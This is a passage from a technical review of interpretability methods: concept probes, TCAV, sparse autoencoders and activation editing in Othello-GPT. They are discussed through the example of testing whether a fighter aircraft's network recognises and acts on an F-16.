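Maji and colleagues knew of the problem. Their roughly 70,000 images came from only ten photographers, who tended to visit the same airports. For each variant, they compared every pair of images by photographer, date, airline and airport, and kept the 100 most varied images. The baseline's accuracy then fell substantially, so part of its earlier success had come from these regularities. They did not put different photographers into the training and test sets, so some regularities may remain. They also warn users to cut off the banner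 at the bottom of each image, which gives the photographer's name and could be used by a probe.

Sharma cropped the images to the aircraft, which removes much of the background but leaves the livery and the viewing angle. An engineer can do better by photographing both types on the same runway in the same weather, and by testing the probe on images from an airfield that isn't in the training data.

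### Single units and combinations of units

Early work on image networks looked for concepts in single units. In these networks, a unit is usually a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. The filter's output is a map of where it responds.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched filters to concepts automatically. They assembled a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each filter they found the level that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with the regions that people had labelled for each concept:

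IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A filter counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if its IoU score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. But the cut-off on responses also limits the scores. If a filter marks 0.5% of all positions and a concept fills 5% of them, the filter scores only 0.1 even if every position it marks is inside the concept.

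When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the last convolutional layer of one network, as Godfrey and colleagues later did in the test described above, 80% fewer distinct concepts matched a unit. The labels can be misleading, though, since one of the highest-scoring filters in another network responded to both jets and white ellipsoids.

The most relevant result for the F-16 test comes from a later study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). It examined a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The labels included airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway, but not "airplane", and the aviation scenes did not always contain an airplane. Even so, unit 150, one of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, responded to airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%. On a separate collection of images,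 a simple threshold on this filter distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Training for one task can evidently produce a detector for something else that helps with that task. The engineer needs this to happen in a network that outputs only actions.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with airplanes and the accuracy on images without them. If both were 85.6% and one image in 500 showed an airplane, about 1% of the images unit 150 flagged would show one. Unit 150 also detects airplanes in general, not a particular type of fighter.

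Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested how much better a combination of filters detects a concept than a single filter. Using nearly the same dataset, they learned one weight per filter for each concept, and these weights form a vector for the concept. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the combination matched or beat the best single filter for 88.1% of concepts at deciding whether the concept was in an image, and for 75.7% at marking where it was. For airplanes, the combination marked a sensible region even in images where it did relatively badly, while the best single filter did so only in images where it did better.

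Most categories of concept needed about 50 filters before accuracy on the yes-or-no task stopped rising. Filters also responded to several concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so turning it up to inject "sheep" would also partly inject "horse". Fong and Vedaldi's results are thus good evidence that concepts are stored in the distributed way that worried Porter and colleagues, and evidence that a linear combination of filters can often recover them.

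The combinations did worst on concepts with few training examples. In that layer, a single filter beat the combination on the yes-or-no task for 133 concepts, and 103 of those had 20 training examples or fewer. An engineer with only a handful of photographs of a new foreign fighter would face the same shortage.

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods*, later adapted Net2Vec to check the safety of networks that detect objects for automated driving. Schwalbe trained probes for concepts that the networks do not output, such as "eye", and used them to check rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" while the network ran. The checks uncovered a substantial number of errors. Other researchers have questioned whether one vector per concept is enough. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) fits local vectors and studies their distribution,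 instead of training a single global vector as Net2Vec does. If the vectors for F-16s seen from below and from the side formed separate groups, the engineer would need a vector for each view.

### Testing whether the output depends on the concept

A good detector does not tell the engineer whether the network's decision depends on the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, addressed this with a method called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". The analyst trains a linear probe to separate examples of a concept from random images, and takes the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary as the concept activation vector *v*. If *g*(*h*) is the score that the remaining layers give to some output, the sensitivity of that output to the concept is

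*S* = limit of [*g*(*h* + *εv*) − *g*(*h*)] / *ε* as *ε* shrinks to zero

The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which *S* is positive. For the fighter, *g* could be the score for "attack". A TCAV score of 0.9 would then mean that a tiny push towards "F-16" raises the attack score in 90% of the test images.

Any set of images yields a vector, even a random set, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed a spurious result in which dots appeared to matter for recognising zebras. In one case, 30 pictures per concept were enough to find that an image classifier relied on arms to recognise dumbbells. When the distinction between two related concepts matters, Kim and colleagues also recommend training the probe on both, for example on F-16s and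 F-35s rather than on F-16s and random photographs.

TCAV is in effect steering with an infinitely small strength. It shows which way the output starts to move, but a network can respond differently to a full-sized step. It also steers the activation along the probe's own direction, which is often the wrong one.

### One vector to read, another to write

In the relabelled network described earlier, the reading and writing vectors differed because of how the layer stored its concepts. They can also differ because two things vary together in the data. Suppose a layer has two axes, with the aircraft type on axis 1 and a background cue, such as the look of a military runway, on axis 2. The average activation is (0, 0) for other aircraft and (1, 0.8) for F-16s, so the difference of means is *d* = (1, 0.8). Within each group, the points scatter around their average with the covariance matrix

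Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The ones mean that each axis has a variance of 1. The 0.8 means that images further along axis 1 also tend to be further along axis 2. If both clouds are bell-shaped with this same scatter, the best linear probe is *w* = Σ⁻¹*d*:

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

*w* = (1/0.36) × (1 − 0.64, −0.8 + 0.8) = (1, 0)

The best probe doesn't use the background (axis 2), although F-16s also differ from other aircraft on that axis. The position on axis 1 predicts the position on axis 2 equally well for both groups, so axis 2 adds no new information.

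Suppose that a later layer responds when the values on the two axes add up to more than 1.5. It responds to the average F-16, whose values add up to 1.8. The engineer starts from the average for other aircraft, (0, 0), and tries each vector.

| Vector added | Accuracy of that vector as a detector | New state | Sum | Does the later layer respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, once | 69.1% | (1, 0) | 1.0 | No |
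| Difference of means, once | 68.4% | (1, 0.8) | 1.8 | Yes |
| Difference of means, twice | 68.4% | (2, 1.6) | 3.6 | Yes |

The two vectors detect F-16s almost equally well, but only the difference of means reproduces the effect of a typical F-16 when injected. An engineer who chose the more accurate detector would inject the probe direction, see no effect, and might conclude that the later layer does not respond to F-16s.

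Increasing the strength is a poor remedy because it produces an unusual state. Adding the probe direction twice gives (2, 0), which activates the later layer. But only about 2% of real F-16 images would produce a state at least that far from the F-16 average, after accounting for the shape of the distribution, compared with about 61% for (2, 1.6).

The engineer can also recover the difference of means from the probe by multiplying it by the covariance, which gives Σ*w* = (1, 0.8). Since *w*·*d* = 1, the pair fits the safer swap formula given earlier, with *w* used to measure the concept and *d* to write it.

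Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain imaging in 2014. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied it to image networks, using concepts they could add or remove. They stamped text onto photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and exchanged the parts of computer-drawn birds. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they knew which way the activation should move. In a network with 13 convolutional layers, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the probe was, at every layer and for all three kinds of image. The probe was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is what it was trained to do.

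The difference of means has a drawback too, because it injects the background as well as the aircraft. In the example, the engineer who adds *d* injects "F-16, and probably a military runway". If the later layer triggers an attack, the runway may be the reason. The probe direction injects an F-16 without the runway, and the lack of response shows that the later layer needs some of the background cue before it reacts. The right vector therefore depends on whether the test is about a typical F-16 in its usual surroundings or the aircraft alone. To isolate the aircraft, an engineer with a good simulator could follow Pahde and colleagues and render the same scene twice, changing only the aircraft, so that subtraction cancels the background.

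### Probes that score well for the wrong reason

A probe with many adjustable weights can learn a task by itself, as the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues did. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read the part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of language connects words to these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

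| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are indistinguishable by accuracy alone. But the larger network learned random labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective by 5.4 points. An engineer choosing where to inject a concept should compare layers on both measures.

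In the aircraft example, an individual airframe corresponds to a word, since spotters photograph the same aircraft repeatedly. The engineer could assign each airframe a random type and train the probe on those labels. If the probe still did well on new photographs of the same airframes, it would be identifying individual aircraft, and its accuracy on the real types might not carry over to an F-16 that wasn't in the training photographs.

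*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks after testing a method that probes a language model through a prompt. The method scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests had found it the most selective. The paper attributes this conflict to the control's mistaken assumption that the activations don't contain the random labels. If the activations identify a word, they also determine its random label. A high control score therefore shows that a probe can memorise, but does not prove that it memorised when it learned the real task.

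Despite this criticism, the method is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to test for a particular shortcut. Its probes predict whether a state taken from a language model's written reasoning will work when swapped into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes at the main layers scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection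 1. The same control would work for a probe that detects aircraft types, with the type labels shuffled among photographs that have the same background.

Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the network. In an extreme case, a linear probe recovered random labels from ELMo 71.2% of the time. ELMo cannot have used these labels, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after it was trained.

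An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that a network may also not rely on information that would have helped it. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a name written at the bottom. In one version the caption was always right, so a network could have ignored the picture. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see what they had learned. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption, even where the caption was always right. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption. This is only indirect evidence about probes, because the caption was a cue in the image and was not known to be readable at a given layer. But a fighter's network might similarly detect an aircraft's markings and base its decision on the shape, in which case injecting the markings would do nothing.

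### Whether the network has the concept "airplane"

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret filters like unit 150. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses a deliberately modest standard, by which having a concept means having certain abilities and does not require consciousness. By that standard, Räz sees evidence that networks learn how concepts relate to each other, for instance that airplanes are relevant to hangars. But Räz thinks the methods for identifying which concept a network has learned are unreliable, for two reasons.

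Network Dissection picks the best match from a fixed list of concepts, which may not include the one the network detects. TCAV lets the analyst supply any examples, but examples never determine what a concept means, because every picture of an airplane also fits other descriptions. Räz suggests that the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". More pictures of ordinary airplanes would not rule this out, because they all show shiny tubes.

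Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets a stricter standard, under which part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or changing it disrupts the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben accepts TCAV as evidence that networks learn some human concepts, but doubts that single units represent them. The IoU threshold of 0.04 is very low, and in one network as many as 37 units counted as detectors for "airplane". Freiesleben expects removing all 37 would barely affect the network's ability to detect airplanes.

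That prediction is based on experiments with other units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removed units one at a time and concluded that the units carry information specialised to a few classes. Freiesleben finds this unconvincing because accuracy on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, although in one extreme case it fell by 50%.

Removing units in groups does much more damage. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed the four filters that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 filters reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed. When the 20 most important filters for each class were removed, accuracy at recognising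 that class fell to 53.0% on average. A small group of units can therefore be essential to one output, which counts against the strongest reading of Freiesleben's scepticism. However, Bau and colleagues chose the filters by their effect on recognising a scene, not by their labels, so the experiment does not show that the filters labelled "airplane" function as the network's concept of an airplane.

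The argument over single units matters less for injection because an engineer can use a vector that spans the whole layer. Freiesleben's two conditions also apply to such a vector, and they amount to asking whether an engineer can find and insert the concept in the F-16 test.

Räz's objection is harder to escape, but it does not always invalidate the test. Suppose the network has no category for F-16s, only one for "small grey jet with a single tail fin". If real F-16s activate that category and the engineer injects it, the test still predicts how the network will treat an ordinary F-16. The test can fail for an F-16 in bright display colours, because the network may not put it in the category, and it fails for other jets that fit the description, because the network cannot tell them from F-16s. Räz recommends locating the same concept with several independent methods and testing those methods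 on synthetic images in which the intermediate concepts are also labelled. For aircraft, this would mean rendering every combination of shape, paint and tail fin and checking which of these features the vector tracks.

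## Studies that break activations into features without labels

All the methods so far start from a concept that the engineer has already named and can illustrate with labelled pictures. They can miss a category that the network uses but nobody thought to collect pictures of, such as "small grey jet with a single tail fin". A sparse autoencoder first finds recurring patterns in a network's activations without labels, and people then work out what each pattern means.

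The autoencoder is a small second network that engineers train on activations recorded from the first, whose weights stay fixed. It has a dictionary of features, usually many more than the layer has units. Each feature *i* has a vector *eᵢ* for reading and a vector *dᵢ* for writing. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active in an activation *h*:

*fᵢ* = max(0, *eᵢ*·*h* + *bᵢ*)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the writing vectors:

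*ĥ* = *c* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Training sets the vectors and the constants *bᵢ* and *c* to minimise, on average over the recorded activations,

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*|*dᵢ*|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. Without this penalty, such a large dictionary could reconstruct the activations in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Some designs, known as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the *K* most active features.

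If a network stores concepts in superposition, each activation is a sum of a few overlapping concept directions, and a good dictionary should recover those directions. The engineer would then look up "F-16" in the dictionary and find one vector for detecting the concept and another for injecting it.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In the best-known demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token (a word or piece of a word), and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

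One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. In several languages, it was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how increasing the feature's activation made the model's answers focus on the bridge.

Another feature is better evidence for the value of working without labels. It first looked like a detector for a misspelled variable name. Templeton and colleagues found that it also responded to division by zero, to invalid inputs, and to the same misspelling in three programming languages, but not to misspellings in ordinary English. It seems to represent errors in code generally, a category that an engineer listing concepts to probe for could easily have left out.

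The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is accurate only when the feature is strongly active. The feature also activated weakly for other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. An engineer who ignored weak activations would miss an aircraft that the network detects only weakly. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present, which matters to a test engineer at least as much as false alarms.

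### Which concepts get a feature

A larger dictionary can split one feature into several narrower ones. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest of the three dictionaries became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. Similarly, "aircraft" might split into "airliner" and "fighter", and "fighter" into individual types. Splitting is harmless if the engineer can find all the pieces, and the F-16 test needs some splitting because a general aircraft feature would be too broad.

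Rare concepts need large dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. In four categories of concept, a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency in the text was at least about 1 divided by the number of live features, meaning features that are ever active. A dictionary would need about a billion live features to reach that threshold for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million, since 65% of its features were dead.

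This is encouraging for aircraft, because the engineer chooses the pictures used to train the dictionary. Each variant makes up 1% of the FGVC-Aircraft photographs, so if the same rule held for images, a dictionary of a few thousand features would be more than large enough to include one for the F-16A/B. But Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency matters in the dictionary's training data or in the network's, because the two datasets were so similar. Adding F-16 pictures to the dictionary's training data would not help if the network had been trained on almost none.

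### Features with holes in them

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an effect related to splitting but less benign, which they call absorption. In one dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to detect words that start with "S". It responded to most such words but not to "short", although the model could spell it. A separate feature for the word "short" responded instead, and its writing vector included a little of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer.

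The sparsity penalty causes some general features to stay inactive when a more specific feature is active. Suppose a layer represents any fighter with a direction *a*, and what is specific to the F-16 with a perpendicular direction *b*, both of length one. An F-16 then produces *a* + *b*. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, the penalty is 2*λ*. A single feature along *a* + *b* rebuilds the activation just as well with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours an "F-16" feature that includes the fighter part, and a "fighter" feature that stays inactive whenever an F-16 appears.

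Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They then found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it.

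Absorption is less of a risk for a narrow concept than for a broad one, but the F-16 has subtypes too. If the dictionary has a feature for F-16s in display colours, the main F-16 feature may not activate on those aircraft. Absorption also affects injection. If an F-35 produces *a* + *c*, adding the F-16 feature gives 2*a* + *b* + *c*, which has twice the usual amount of "fighter" and still contains the F-35. If the F-35 feature has also absorbed the fighter part, removing it at the same time gives exactly *a* + *b*. So replacing one type's feature with another's could work where only adding one would not.

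### Different dictionaries from the same data

If a dictionary revealed the network's own concepts, retraining it should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a match as shared if both the reading vectors and the writing vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

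Dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their features for the small language model Pythia 160M (about 33,000 features per dictionary) and 30% for Llama 3 8B (131,000 per dictionary). Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in another dictionary responded to fragments of words. That concept is about as narrow as "F-16", and whether a dictionary had a feature for it depended on the random seed.

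How much dictionaries disagree depends on their design. Those trained with the sparsity penalty above agreed more than TopK ones, and smaller dictionaries agreed more than larger ones. Longer training also increased agreement, although *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports limits to what more data can achieve. An engineer who finds no F-16 feature could reasonably train another dictionary before giving up, and has more reason to trust a feature that appears in several dictionaries.

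How well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations is a poor guide to whether it has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### Comparisons with probes

An engineer with labelled pictures of F-16s could train an ordinary probe instead, so the dictionary is useful here only if it adds something. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks for language models, such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained small probes on the 16 or 128 dictionary features that differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether choosing the best method on validation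 data gave better results when these probes were added to five standard methods.

With plenty of clean data, the new probes were selected on 14 tasks, but average accuracy on the test data fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected dictionaries to help more in difficult conditions, because a probe using a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn misleading patterns than one using thousands of raw numbers. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as unequal as 95 to 5, and wrong labels on up to half the data. Dictionaries gave no advantage on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, probes on dictionary features often did worse than ordinary ones.

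One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature scored 0.99 on English sentences (guessing scores 0.5) but only 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The concept is as concrete as an aircraft type, and the feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the phrase in French.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for dictionary features on one dataset, which may partly reflect a weak comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking each feature's maximum over the whole text, as Anthropic had done, raised the share of tasks on which dictionary features won from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text.

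Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar failure in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by tricks absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on the new tricks. Further training of the dictionary on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given only the dictionary's reconstruction, which had probably lost some of the relevant information.

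This result, together with other groups' negative results, led Smith and colleagues to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They did not call the autoencoders useless, and they were cautious about the cause. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent. A probe would then succeed by combining many concepts, and the dictionary would be correct to have no single entry for harmful intent. A fighter's network could similarly recognise F-16s without a separate category for them.

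### Better uses and newer designs

Dictionaries have done better at revealing things that nobody was looking for. *Position* (2025) argues that they are suited to this purpose, and that other methods suit concepts people already know. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried to distinguish human writing from a chatbot's, one of the most useful features responded mainly to punctuation. This revealed a flaw in their dataset, where the chatbot's texts ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. Smith and colleagues found similar flaws in their own data. Simpler methods could probably have found these flaws too, but the dictionaries made them easy to notice.

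Breaking activations into features could help with the problem from the previous section, that a direction for "F-16" may also represent runways. The engineer can list the features that differ most between F-16 and F-35 photographs. If one of them responds to desert runways, the engineer needs to change the photographs before using them to make an injection vector.

Newer designs try to repair specific faults. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and the small ones have to rebuild the activation alone, which discourages holes in the general features. Smith and colleagues considered them promising. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation, and a crosscoder shares one dictionary between several layers. Smith and colleagues expected neither to change the overall picture soon. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses sparse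 coding to look for more consistent concepts. Sparse coding computes the feature strengths by solving an optimisation problem for each activation. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found the newer ones slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Is there a feature for one aircraft variant?

In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), one design tested on an image network had single features that perfectly matched a few classes of image, including the English springer, a dog breed. The dataset had only ten classes and no other dog breed, so a feature for dogs in general would have scored just as well. According to *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), a feature can keep its meaning across collections of photographs, as long as the concept appears in them.

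Features often don't match the categories that people use. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes one that responded to several species of bird with a white throat and a darker eye region. A feature that appears to represent the F-16 might similarly detect a single tail fin, and injecting it would not give the later layers information about which single-finned jet was present.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They compared dictionaries for two widely used image networks with human labels for details of birds, such as a striped belly. Combinations of up to three features matched the labels better than single features did, but every dictionary did much worse than a linear probe. They then used an image editor to change one detail of a bird while keeping its pose and background,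 and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. The features tended to respond correctly in trained dictionaries, but this effect nearly vanished in untrained ones. Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the labels better but responded less correctly to the edits. In one TopK design, correct responses peaked at a small dictionary size and dropped sharply at larger sizes. An engineer who picks a dictionary by how well its features match labelled photographs could therefore pick a bad one, and should also test it on scenes where only the aircraft changes.

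Sharma came closest to finding an aircraft-variant feature, using a dictionary of 8,192 features trained on the last stage of the aircraft classifier described earlier. The dictionary explained 99.8% of the variance. Sharma ranked small patches of the test images by how strongly they activated each feature. The top 50 patches all came from images of the Boeing 737 for one feature, the Boeing 747 for another and the Dash 8 for a third.

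These are aircraft families, and the 737 family includes both the 737-300 and the 737-400, so the result does not show that any feature can tell variants apart. That limitation would not matter for the F-16 and the F-35, which are different families. Reliability is the bigger problem, because the 737 feature mostly detects the rear landing gear and may well not activate on a 737 in flight with its wheels up. The top 50 patches also give no evidence about weaker activations, where the Golden Gate Bridge feature was least reliable. Sharma chose eight features by hand for close study, none of them for the F-16, and the network had learned to name aircraft families rather than only to choose actions.

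Sharma also tested whether the classifier relied on these eight features. Blurring the part of the image around a feature's strongest patch changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random part of the same size. Setting the feature to zero across the whole image never changed the prediction. The features were strongest at parts of the aircraft that affect the prediction, but the classifier had enough other evidence to make the same prediction without any one feature. Turning on a single feature may likewise be too little to make a network classify an F-35 as an F-16.

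## Experiments in which the correct result of an insertion is known

Setting a feature to zero, as Sharma did, only shows whether a network depended on it. To judge an insertion, an engineer also has to know what the network should do afterwards. People may not agree on that for a fighter's decisions, but in a board game the rules determine it.

### Changing one square in Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as "E6", and learned to predict the next move. It never received the rules, the colours of the discs or a picture of the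 board. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%, which shows that the network had not simply memorised the games.

A network could do this by keeping track of the board internally. Li and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to classify each square as empty, black or white, and at the best layer the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. They then tried to edit this internal board by picking one square in a game in progress and adjusting the network's activation in small steps until the probe classified that square differently. The network then finished computing its prediction.

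Changing a disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, and the rules determine exactly which. Li and colleagues compared the *N* legal moves on the altered board with the network's *N* most probable moves, counting an error for each illegal move it included and each legal one it left out. The average was 2.68 errors per board without the edit and 0.12 with it. An illegal move in the top *N* displaces a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors, which means the list was completely correct for at least 94% of the boards.

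Another 1,000 test boards were positions that no legal game can reach. On these boards, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can therefore apply the rules correctly even when an edit puts it in a state that corresponds to no ordinary input.

Later layers could undo the edit. In one case that Li and colleagues traced, the probe's output returned to the original colour one layer after the change, because later layers also use information from earlier moves that the edit had not touched. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the network to the end, and after a few repetitions the old colour stopped coming back. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes more generally that one layer may be enough to read a network's representation of the world, but that controlling it may take several. An injected F-16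 would face the same kind of correction from the camera input.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler edit. Linear probes had done badly in the original study because of how the discs were labelled. Othello-GPT stores each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the same black disc changes category every turn. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Adding the probe's vector for the new category at every layer reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which is about as good as the original method. Erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

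*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a re-examination, calculated how much of the board one could predict without working out which discs change colour. It concluded that the evidence for an internal board is strongest with the relative labels. A fighter's network might similarly store "threat to my side" rather than the type of aircraft. An engineer who probed for "F-16" would then get an unclear result and might wrongly blame distributed representation instead of the choice of label.

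The network doesn't always seem to need its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. This differs from the usual account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, in which the network first updates the board and then computes the legal moves. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut. Editing the internal board still worked in 1,000 endgames, with 0.112 errors on average.

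### The same edit under other rules

Othello may be a favourable game for these experiments. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) trained the same kind of network on standard Othello and on three simpler versions. In the first, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. The second keeps the normal placement rule, but discs never change colour. The third makes both changes.

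They tried two kinds of edit at a single layer. One moves the activation along the linear probe's directions. The other replaces the whole activation with the output of a small network trained to convert a description of the board into an activation. An edit scores +1 if the prediction matches the altered board and −1 if it still matches the old one, counting only moves that the edit should affect. The table also shows the linear probe's skill, where 0 is no better than guessing the most common answer and 1 is perfect.

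| Rules | Probe skill | Edit along the probe | Overwriting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Easier placement | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Easier placement, fixed colours | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, fixed colours | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

In the bottom row, the edit is useless even though the probe is perfect. Under those rules, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. The network never has to represent colour separately, and its training data doesn't show how the rules would treat a disc of the "wrong" colour. Similarly, if every F-16 in the training data of a fighter's network was friendly, the network might have had no reason to separate an aircraft's type from its allegiance.

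For standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues also found that a single edit can be enough if it is made at the right layer. Edits worked best after the fourth and fifth of the eight layers and failed from the sixth onward, where the network had already begun computing its moves. Repeating the edit at every layer is safer when the right one is unknown, but *MetaOthello* (2026), which edited all eight layers at once, warns that this may change the network too much.

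### How a swap works

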